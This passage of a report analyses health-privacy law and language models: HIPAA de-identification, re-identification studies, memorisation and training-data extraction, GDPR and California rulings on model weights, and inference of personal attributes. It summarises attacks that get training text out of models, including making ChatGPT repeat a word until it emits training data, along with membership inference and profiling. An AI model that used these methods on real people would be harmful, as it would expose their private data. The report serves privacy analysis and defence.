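- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
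- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- identifiers of vehicles and of devices;
- web addresses and IP addresses;
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, if a neurologist wrote that her patient's epilepsy came back in March 2026, the month would have to be removed but the year could stay. Doctors' names do not have to be removed because they are not on the method's list of identifiers, although other laws may protect them.

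Under HHS's guidance on de-identification, a hospital must remove a listed identifier from free text, as from any other part of a record, if it is recognisable as an identifier. In one of HHS's examples, the hospital may keep the unexplained words "Newark, NJ" in a patient's intake notes, because nobody can tell whether they refer to her home, her previous doctor's location or the site of a car crash.

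Safe Harbor also requires that the covered entity have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify a patient. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital fails the test if it knows that a note describes a patient as a former president of the state university, that the records include a birth of unusually many babies reported in the press, or that the recipient has a way to identify the patients.

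Reading research on re-identification does not give a hospital actual knowledge that its data could identify patients. HHS says that hospitals need not assume every recipient has researchers' skills, because Safe Harbor is meant to be a simple method. Therefore, no published experiment can by itself make a Safe Harbor dataset non-compliant.

### Expert Determination

The other method, Expert Determination, requires someone with suitable knowledge of statistical methods to find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. It does not list specific identifiers to remove. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree, but will review their experience if it investigates.

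HHS has not set a number for "very small" and says the same dataset can be safe in one setting and not in another. Its reference points include an estimate that birth year, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

To identify the person in a unique record, an attacker also needs a source of names, such as a voter register, and a way to match its entries to the records. Experts therefore ask how stable each detail is, who else holds it and how distinctive it is. A birth date is easier to match than a blood pressure reading because it never changes and appears in public registers, while blood pressure changes constantly and readings rarely appear outside the hospital.

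If the risk is too high, the expert can have details deleted, made less specific or slightly altered. A common target is *k*-anonymity, which means that at least *k* people share each combination of details an attacker could use to identify someone. HHS does not prescribe a value for *k*. *k*-anonymity suits a table with columns for age and sex better than a doctor's narrative, where the distinctive detail might be a job, a hobby or how an accident happened.

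Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because technology improves. HHS allows this but does not require it, and data that a hospital has already released keep their de-identified status after the date passes.

American developers that receive only de-identified notes have few HIPAA duties. HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* confirms that a cloud provider in that position is not a business associate. The same notes could still be personal data in Europe, because the GDPR's test for anonymous data looks beyond the intended recipients.

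### The limited data set

HIPAA recognises a "limited data set", a category between identified notes and de-identified data. To create one, a hospital removes 16 types of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and record numbers, but may leave in towns, ZIP codes and full dates. The result is still protected health information (PHI), and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations.

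The recipient of a limited data set must sign a data use agreement that states the permitted uses and who may receive the data, and forbids the recipient to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA requires no such agreement for de-identified notes, which a hospital may sell or post online.

### How many identifiers software misses

A hospital can remove only the identifiers it finds, and people do not find them reliably. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a 2008 study in which 14 clinicians marked identifiers in 130 notes by hand. Their recall ranged from 63% to 94%.

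*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared two purpose-built de-identification tools, some simpler baselines and eight language models on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers, about 53 per note. An identifier counted as missed if its text still appeared in the output.

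| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| General name-finding model plus pattern rules | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| Stanford's TiDE | 75.9% | Not listed here |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TiDE, which normally also checks each note against a list of the patient's known names and numbers. The researchers switched this off so that every system received the same text. The language models' lead was much smaller on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained mostly standard identifiers.

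The language models most often missed local references, such as "TCH" for the hospital, the name of a building or a four-digit pager number. In one run, Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local references. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, Sonnet missed 13 local references but also deleted more harmless text. The researchers had found the categories by studying errors on the same 100 notes, so the improvement would probably be smaller at a hospital whose shorthand nobody had studied.

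The models also deleted 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of them, and all were real identifiers. In the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, re-annotation raised the total number of marked identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. Recall for this software is usually measured against human labels, so published figures can be too high or too low.

Palacios and colleagues argue that HIPAA requires the removal of hospital and building names, because Safe Harbor's last category covers any unique characteristic. This is a cautious reading, and others are possible. Safe Harbor lists identifiers of the patient and those close to her, whereas a hospital's name applies to thousands of people. The name still helps narrow down who the patient is. The researchers note that information in news reports was enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their entries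 in Washington State's hospital data, which included the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no patient names.

### Re-identifying patients from scrubbed notes

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that medical notes would still point to their patients even if software removed every identifier, because the remaining text is connected to who the patient is. For example, a note that mentions pregnancy and a love of dressage suggests a woman who lives in a wealthy area, even with her address and date of birth removed.

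They tested this on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system. They removed identifying details from the notes with Philter, a widely used tool, and set aside 10% of the patients for testing. Using notes from most of the remaining patients, they trained a small language model (110 million parameters) to predict six facts from a scrubbed note: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the note's year and month.

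#### Predicting the borough

The researchers scored the borough predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a model ranks cases. The AUC for Brooklyn is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Brooklyn patient a higher Brooklyn score than a randomly chosen patient from elsewhere. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The overall figure is an average over the six possible answers (the five boroughs and "other"). An AUC of 78% therefore does not mean that the model names the right borough 78% of the time.

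| What the model read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Original, identified note | 82.78 |

Scrubbing lowered the model's score by less than five points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from the text that the law considers safe to share. The figures support a weaker version of that claim. A patient's address would reveal her borough almost perfectly, so the modest score on the original notes suggests that few of them included one and that there was little for scrubbing to remove. Philter may also have missed some identifiers. The Texas results show that software tends to miss the names of local clinics, which can reveal the borough. The diagnosis-only result avoids that problem, but it is only 8.57 points better than chance.

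The model recovered patients' sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, which is unsurprising because Safe Harbor allows notes to include it. The model did better than chance on all six facts after training on only 1,000 notes.

#### From borough to person

The researchers then simulated an attacker who predicts the six facts, searches a patient list for everyone who matches, and picks one match at random. The attacker may accept several likely answers for each fact, which makes the group of matches larger but more likely to include the right patient. If *P* is the probability that the group includes the right patient and *n* is the group's size, the chance of picking that patient is *P*/*n*. For example, an attacker whose group of 118 people includes the right patient 40% of the time succeeds 0.34% of the time.

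That was also the highest success rate in any setting tested. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common answers succeeded in at most 0.0091% of cases, so reading the notes made success about 37 times as likely.

The researchers assumed that the attacker has a complete list of the hospital's patients, with each one's insurance type and month of visit. Voter registers do not record those details, though a stolen hospital or insurance database might. They also assumed that he has notes from the same hospital, labelled with the correct answers, to train the model. An outsider would rarely have either, and someone who had both would already know a good deal about the patients.

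The success rate also depends on the length of the list. Guessing the most common answers works about as well as drawing a name from the whole list, so a success rate of 0.0091%, or 1 in 11,000, suggests that the list contained roughly the 17,000 test patients. If the list were ten times as long, each matching group would be about ten times as large, and the best result would fall from 0.34% to about 0.034%. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. That estimate is much too high for this attack, because the rate falls as the list grows.

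An attacker who names one person for each note would also be wrong more than 99% of the time and could not tell which guesses were right. But 0.34% is an average, and the risk varies widely among patients. A patient with an unusual combination of facts may be alone in her group, which would make her risk far higher.

In other respects, the experiment understates the risk. The model was tiny by current standards, processed one note at a time and did not use the patient's age, which Safe Harbor allows in most people's records. The attacker chose at random within the group instead of searching the web for the job, accident or hobby described in a note. Language models with web search already identify some forum users this way. Jiang and colleagues did not test such models on medical records, but nothing suggests that they would do worse with a detailed medical history.

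Their experiment shows that deleting the 18 identifiers leaves a measurable link to the patient, and that the link is strongest for someone who already holds records from the same hospital. It does not show that strangers can identify most patients from scrubbed notes. They propose access controls that become stricter as the risk rises, regular audits of recipients, and notices telling patients that de-identification reduces risk without removing it. The contract HIPAA requires for limited data sets already does a little of this, and HIPAA could require a similar contract for de-identified notes.

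### Larkfield's 200,000 notes

HIPAA offers Larkfield six routes to a training set, and the hospital has to cooperate in all of them.

| Route | Could Larkfield sell the model to others? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own operations | No | Larkfield must use only the notes it needs |
| Patients' authorisation | Yes, if the form says so | Few patients would sign |
| Research waiver | Doubtful | A board must approve, and nobody may reuse the notes |
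| Limited data set | Doubtful | Only research, public health or operations |
| Safe Harbor | Yes | Finding every identifier |
| Expert Determination | Yes | Larkfield also holds the original notes |

If Larkfield only wants to write better summaries for this hospital, the first route is enough. The contract must authorise the training, and Larkfield must not use the model for its other customers. When the contract ends, Larkfield must, if feasible, return or destroy the PHI it still holds "in any form". Whether this includes the model depends on what the model has retained.

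With patients' signed authorisation, Larkfield could use their notes for almost any purpose. But if the notes came from 80,000 patients and 15% signed, it would have only about 30,000 notes, probably with too few from the sickest patients, who are preoccupied with their illness. A research waiver or a limited data set would suit a university studying how well models summarise notes. Larkfield could join such a study, but under the rules it could not add the notes to its commercial training set afterwards.

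To build a product it can sell, Larkfield needs de-identified data and a contract that lets it create that data. At the density found in Texas, 200,000 notes would contain about 10.6 million identifiers. Software with 96% recall would miss about 426,000 of them, and software with 76% recall would miss about 2.6 million. Most would be dates, and Larkfield's notes may be shorter than the Texas notes, which were about children with cancer. But Safe Harbor sets no acceptable error rate, so Larkfield could not be sure it had met the standard. It could improve its chances by checking each note against the hospital's own list of the patient's names, numbers and appointments.

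Larkfield also holds the original notes, because it summarises them, so it could match a scrubbed note to its original by comparing the text. It has what Jiang and colleagues' attacker has, and the hospital knows this. The hospital might therefore have actual knowledge that Larkfield can identify the patients, which would rule out Safe Harbor. The argument isn't conclusive, because HIPAA lets a hospital keep a key to data that it has de-identified, so the existence of an identified copy can't always rule out Safe Harbor. But the hospital's permission to keep a key is not a safe basis for sharing the notes with a vendor that will use them for itself.

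Expert Determination handles both problems better because the expert judges the remaining risk instead of requiring that every identifier be removed. An expert could have Larkfield replace missed names with invented ones, remove notes about very rare events, and keep the training team from accessing the original notes. The expert could also limit the finding to two years. Larkfield would pay more for this than for a scrubbing tool, but it would have a document to show HHS.

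With some exceptions, California law forbids anyone to re-identify patient data that were de-identified under HIPAA's standard, and any contract to sell or license such data must include that ban. The hospital can also require Larkfield never to publish the notes, to train only the models named in the contract, and to tell the hospital if anyone identifies a patient. The hospital has to get those promises before it agrees, because HIPAA will no longer protect the notes once Larkfield has de-identified them.

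## Whether the trained model itself contains personal data

After training, a developer can delete the training text and keep only the model. If the model contains information about identifiable people, privacy law still applies to it. Larkfield might then have to destroy its summarising model when the hospital's contract ends, and would need a legal basis just to keep a copy of its chatbot.

### How a model retains a passage

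A model's weights determine how likely each token is to follow the text so far, rather than storing sentences as a database does. The probability that the model produces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If, after a given opening, a model assigns 99% probability to each correct token of a 50-token passage, it will produce the passage in about 60% of attempts. At 50% per token, it would do so about once in a quadrillion attempts. A model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data.

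Each training step on a passage adjusts the model's weights to make that passage slightly more probable. For an ordinary sentence, the same adjustment also helps the model predict thousands of similar ones. But nothing else in the corpus helps to predict a particular phone number, so the model can learn to predict it only by adapting its weights to that number.

Repetition increases memorisation because training adjusts the model's weights on the same text many times. Larger models have more weights in which to retain details of that text. Fine-tuning often runs a small dataset through the model several times, and because it usually comes last, later training does not overwrite what the model learned from that dataset. Language may also matter. Within groups of similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training text, according to *Characterizing Memorization in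 Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

Memorisation differs from the "memory" feature of some chatbots, which saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. A company can look up and delete such notes, but it cannot do this with information in the weights (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Disclosure*).

### The first extraction experiments

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out samples that looked memorised. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were training text, and some of these contained people's names and contact details.

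In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, whose developer had trained it to act as an assistant rather than continue web pages. They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages.

### Measurements on newer models

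Estimates of how much a model memorises depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites figures from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports tests on models whose training data are public. The researchers gave each model the first half of 100-token passages from its training data and checked whether it produced the second half exactly. They used about 1,000 passages per model and tried each one ten times. Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, succeeded in 2.15% of attempts, and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, in 1.28%. The table shows the success rate by how often the passage occurs in the training data, with the number of passages in brackets.

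| Occurrences in the training data | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% (938) | 0.2% (86) |
| 2–9 | 1.1% (36) | 0.9% (703) |
| 10 or more | 48.5% (26) | 2.8% (211) |

Only 26 passages account for nearly 60% of Comma's successes, so repetition clearly matters, but about 40% came from passages that occur once. The 48.5% is based on very few passages, and OLMo 3's much lower rate for frequently repeated text suggests that other features of the training also matter.

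#### Memorised or merely predictable

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen, if the passage is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar ones the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and for about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

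Another of their examples is a method that searches for whatever prompt will make a model produce a given sentence. It worked on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and equally well on a remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, made long after the model's training had ended.

The comparison also identifies memorised passages that nobody could extract in practice. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues attribute a passage to memorisation if its probability exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would count as memorised, but someone making a million attempts per second would need about three million years on average to see it.

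#### Specialised and clinical text

Further training on a narrow subject can make a model memorize much more of its training text. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), researchers further trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on biology tasks. Given a training question about an enzyme and the first eight tokens of its answer, the model reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 42.4% of cases. Such answers are formulaic, so some of these matches probably reflect predictability rather than memorization, and 16 tokens are much easier to match than 50.

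*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman et al., 2021) tested whether BERT, a small language model, could be made to link patients' names to their conditions after training on hospital notes. Simple queries did not meaningfully recover this information. But BERT fills in missing words and does not write long passages, so the result is weak evidence about the summary-writing model Larkfield would train.

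The tests on Comma and OLMo 3 assume that the attacker already has the first 50 tokens of a text. Unlike with a web page, an outsider rarely has these for a private conversation with Larkfield's chatbot, but an ex-partner or colleague who has seen part of it might.

### Detecting that someone's text was used

Extraction gives the attacker text they did not have. In membership inference, the attacker already has the text and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. They compare the probability the model assigns to that text with the probabilities it assigns to similar text from outside the training set.

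The result is a statistical judgement about whether a record was in the training set, which can be sensitive information. If Larkfield trained a model only on the hospital's notes, anyone who showed that a woman's record was in the training set would also show that she had been a patient there. Showing that a public forum post was in the training set would reveal almost nothing new.

A developer may have trained on a passage even if nobody can extract it from the model, because models do not memorise all their training text and attackers do not find everything that models memorise.

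### Hamburg's answer: no

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data, and that merely storing a model is therefore not processing under the GDPR.

The authority's main argument is that tokens and the relations between them lack the link to a particular person that personal data requires. The name "Mia Müller" enters a model as the pieces "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller". In the authority's view, none of these refers to anybody, and the weights record only which pieces tend to follow which. By contrast, the Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property.

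This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because the file stores letters as numbers and no single letter refers to anyone. Mia Müller is identifiable from the order of the pieces, and the model reproduces that order when it outputs a memorised passage. The authority also correctly stressed that no key can restore the whole training set, but this does not protect a woman whose medical history the model outputs.

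The authority's second argument is stronger. It thought that extraction might be too laborious, or even illegal, to count as a reasonably likely means of identifying someone. Attackers need expertise and must compare the output with training data that developers rarely publish. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent on queries did not include their labour or the nine terabytes of text they used for checking. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

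The experiments support part of this argument, because models do not reproduce most passages and some apparent extractions are coincidences. But a person can recognise her own phone number without nine terabytes of text to check it against, and a stranger can check it by calling. Someone who downloads an openly published model may have no safeguards to bypass. Researchers regularly extract text from models, so it is hard to argue that the means of extraction are unlikely to be used.

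HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, states that the EDPB's December 2024 opinion replaces the Hamburg theses and that the authority now applies the opinion. The authority still concentrates its supervision on the safeguards around a model, such as filters.

### The EDPB's answer: it depends

The EDPB considers that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even when the developer did not intend this. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous. Two likelihoods must both be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

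- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not.

Authorities judge whether a model contains personal data as they would for a dataset, by considering the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. The result depends largely on how unusual the training records are and who has access to the weights. A company's internal model may qualify as anonymous more easily than one that anybody can download. Some models automatically count as containing personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice or one designed to answer questions about named individuals from its training data.

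The words "for any data subject" make this a strict test. An average extraction rate of 1% is a poor measure of the risk to a person whose address appears on 30 copied pages. A single passage that can be reliably extracted could be enough to make the model personal data.

The GDPR's test does not catch everything a model memorises. A passage that would take three million years to appear is memorised in Cooper and colleagues' sense, but it is extremely unlikely to be extracted. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* argues that memorised text is in the model whether or not anyone observes it. That describes the model correctly, but the test depends on what people can realistically do.

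#### Views on either side

Academic lawyers mostly expect large trained models to contain personal data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all language models memorise some training data, so the GDPR can apply to them after training ends. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, told Germany's federal data protection authority that researchers had extracted training data from every relevant pre-trained model. She thinks someone will very likely identify at least some people from a publicly available general model, since researchers keep trying and succeeding.

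The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a narrower view in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data that it memorised because they occurred often in the training data. People can access these data only with a suitable prompt, so whether the model contains personal data in a given application depends on whether its users are likely to enter such a prompt. On this view, a company that uses a model only to correct spelling might hold no personal data in it, while a search service using the same model would.

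This fits the Court's later approach in EDPS v SRB, which considers separately for each holder whether data is personal. The claim about frequency is less well supported, because Comma also reproduced some passages that occurred only once.

### California's answer: it can

California's AB 1008, signed on 28 September 2024, amended the CCPA to specify that personal information can exist in physical, digital and "abstract digital" formats. Abstract digital formats include compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

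An earlier version of Bauer-Kahan's bill named the "model weights of artificial neural networks" as a possible format for personal information. The law refers to a "system" instead. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, notes that the law does not define the term, which can include the user interface, filters and monitoring around a model. Legislative staff suggested that a company could comply with deletion requests by stopping its system from producing the information, which implies that they cared mainly about output.

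Before the bill was signed, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) asked for regulatory guidance on these ambiguities but did not call for a veto. It warned that applying individual rights to models could discourage their development in California, and urged the state's regulators to consult their European counterparts. It also noted that Hamburg and Bauer-Kahan could both be right, since a model can reproduce some personal information even if nobody can reconstruct all of its training data.

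The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and seven other business associations asked for a veto, arguing that the CCPA already covered personal information in every format and that the new wording would only create confusion. "Model weights are just numbers", they wrote, citing the Hamburg paper. They also disputed Bauer-Kahan's comparison of language models to zip files. The research she cited showed that a trained model can help compress other text, which does not make the model a compressed copy of its training data.

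They were right about that research, but the "just numbers" argument is no better than Hamburg's argument about tokens, since a digital photograph is also just numbers. A better objection is that the word "capable" covers too much. Cooper and colleagues found that a model told to repeat a sentence does so equally well whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Almost any chatbot can therefore output personal information that a user has just typed in, and it can also guess such information without having memorised it. If capability alone were enough, a model trained on no personal information would still count as containing some.

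AB 1008 is best read as recognising that a model can contain personal information, without presuming that every model does. Its reach is limited because the CCPA's exception for publicly available information covers most of what models memorise from the web. The amendment matters more for models trained on private conversations, such as Larkfield's.

### What follows from a yes

If a model contains personal data, storing or copying its weights is a use of personal data that needs a legal basis. Sending them to a company outside the EU is also subject to the GDPR's rules on international transfers. On the Hamburg view, these requirements would not apply until the model produced output about someone.

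The EDPB expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for instance by looking at the data sources and any ruling by an authority or court. The Hamburg authority doubts that companies can do this for large language models, whose training data come mostly from the open internet. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and violations during training do not affect its later use.

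In California, a finding that a model contains personal information would mainly affect trade in models. Francis and colleagues note that buying or licensing such a model would carry the same obligations as buying a database of personal information. If Larkfield licensed the model's weights to another company, that could count as selling its users' conversations, and the users could opt out.

HIPAA has no special rule for models, but its definition of PHI covers identifiable health information in any form or medium. A model that can reproduce a patient's note plausibly contains PHI. Larkfield should therefore plan to delete the hospital's summarising model when the contract ends, unless it can show that the model does not reproduce patients' notes.

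Publishing the weights for anyone to download is the hardest case. Larkfield would be disclosing whatever its model retains to people it cannot identify, who could run any extraction method for as long as they liked. It couldn't recall the copies if someone later found a better attack. A downloader who used the model for business could become a controller for the personal data in it. KC and colleagues suggest a middle position in which memorisation already needs legal justification, and the harm grows as the information becomes accessible outside its original setting. On that view, open release is a much more serious step than training.

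### Supporting a claim of anonymity

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to provide the evidence, and no single measure is enough to prove it. The EDPB expects documentation of the data sources, the measures taken and the attacks tested. An authority that cannot confirm the claim may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

#### Removing duplicates

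Deduplication takes little compute and removes the most exposed passages. If the success rate for all of Comma's test passages had matched the rate for those that occurred once, it would have been about 0.9% instead of 2.15%. Larkfield should also look for near-copies, such as a signature block that a customer pastes into every message. Even after deduplication, a model can still memorise a passage that occurs only once in its training data.

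#### Extraction tests

Larkfield can run a cleaner test than an outsider because it can hold back some conversations before training. Suppose it sets aside 999 at random and scores each by the probability that the model assigns to the second half, given the first. Cooper and colleagues' method then gives each conversation that Larkfield did train on a value

*p* = (1 + number of held-back conversations that score at least as high) / 1,000

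Larkfield counts a conversation as memorised if *p* is at most 1%, meaning that the conversation scores higher than the tenth-highest-scoring held-back conversation. If Larkfield tests 10,000 training conversations, about 100 would pass this threshold by chance. If 500 pass, the model has probably memorised about 400 of them.

A low count is weaker evidence than a high one because the test limits false alarms but cannot measure how much it missed. Another prompt might extract more. The EDPB similarly accepts successful tests only as evidence that a model resists the attacks tested.

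#### Output filters

A filter can block phone numbers or long matches with the training text before a user sees them. This reduces the second of the EDPB's two likelihoods, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter is therefore useful for a chatbot that runs on Larkfield's own servers but offers almost no protection if Larkfield publishes the model.

#### Differential privacy

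Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record, and a training procedure *M* that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. During training, the developer limits how far any one record can move the weights at each step and adds random noise. The EDPB's draft test for inferences similarly compares results with and without John Smith's data, but it sets no numerical threshold.

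The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Leaving aside δ, adding one record can make any outcome at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if ε = 2, and at most e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times as likely if ε = 8. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Larkfield trained on a certain conversation. After studying the model, the attacker could raise that estimate to at most 0.7% if ε = 2, but to 75% if ε = 8. These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less, but the mathematical guarantee alone offers little protection when a developer advertises differential privacy with ε = 8.

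The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each passage is a record, the formula protects the passage, not the person who wrote it. For someone with four passages in the data, the limits multiply, so ε = 2 becomes ε = 8 and the factor rises from 7.4 to 2,981. Larkfield could treat all of one user's conversations as a single record, but this would reduce the model's quality more. Even then, the guarantee would not fully cover the brother in rehab if several relatives had written about him.

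Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record. When the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of training passages, they detected no memorisation of the next 50. But Google judged its quality comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2.

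Few companies would sell a chatbot that far behind. Larkfield could instead start from a modern model and apply differential privacy only when it fine-tunes on its users' conversations. This would protect those conversations but not the web text that the original developer used for training. If Larkfield keeps the model on its own servers, deduplication, tests and filters might persuade an authority that outsiders are very unlikely to obtain anyone's data. Without differential privacy at the level of each user, Larkfield should not publish the weights on the assumption that they are anonymous.

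## Personal attributes inferred from what people write

Even if Larkfield could prove that its chatbot has memorised nothing, a user could still paste a stranger's forum posts into it and ask how old she is, where she lives and whether she is ill. The model would work out an answer from the posts and its general knowledge. Such an answer is an inferred attribute, a fact or guess about a person derived from text that does not state it. Researchers have studied this kind of inference less than memorisation. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, puts attribute inference at 5.8% of the published work.

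### How a model guesses

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that mentions neither a city nor an age. The writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), and the price of karak, a spiced tea. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The tea and the prayer suggest the Gulf, and Industrial Area is a district of Doha. The paper estimates that the writer is 28 to 33 in 2026, which corresponds to being 12 to 17 in 2010. This could be several years too high, since the writer could have been a schoolchild as young as seven in 2010.

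A filter that deletes names, addresses and phone numbers would leave most of these clues in place. Preventing memorisation would not help either, because the model needs no record of the writer, only what it learned about Doha from thousands of other people. Even differential privacy leaves such general knowledge intact. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, point out that developers cannot weaken a model's reasoning without making it less useful. Users therefore often have to protect themselves, which would mean editing their text before posting it.

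### The first measurement

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first comprehensive test of this ability. They took 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles, recording what they could tell about eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth, and rating how certain they were. They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses at each attribute.

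GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. In an example modelled on the data, a commuter complains about always waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 guesses Melbourne, where drivers make these turns. The researchers estimated that the model cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 as long.

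The 85.5% figure covers only the 1,066 attributes, about two per profile, that a human reader had already worked out with reasonable certainty, so it does not show that GPT-4 can discover most facts about most people. The researchers did not check these attributes with the Reddit users, so a wrong assumption shared by the human and the model counted as a success.

The researchers repeated the test after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the places, organisations, dates, ages and other details it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% on the few they had found hardest.

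### Longer histories and newer models

Later systems also collect the text they analyze. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built four cooperating agents that gather a pseudonymous account's posts and compile a profile of its owner (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*).

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used better labels than Staab and colleagues had, because its 208 Reddit users had stated their age and sex in tags next to their usernames. From 93,591 comments, with direct disclosures removed, the system got 80.8% of ages and 88.5% of sexes right. It also recorded which posts each guess relied on, typically about 3% of a user's history. Given only those posts, a model still guessed correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A few posts can therefore reveal a user's personal attributes even if the user was careful in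 hundreds of others.

Chat histories are closer to what Larkfield holds. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves directly, then had Llama 3.3, an open model, guess three attributes. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect guesses.

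| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The country score probably overstates what style and subject matter reveal. The filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. The researchers used their name-finding software only to audit the messages, so place names could remain. Most Brazilians are also identifiable because they write in Portuguese.

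The model's errors followed a pattern. It tended to infer that people who asked technical questions were men and that people who wrote fluent English were American. It identified only half of the women as women, and did not identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group.

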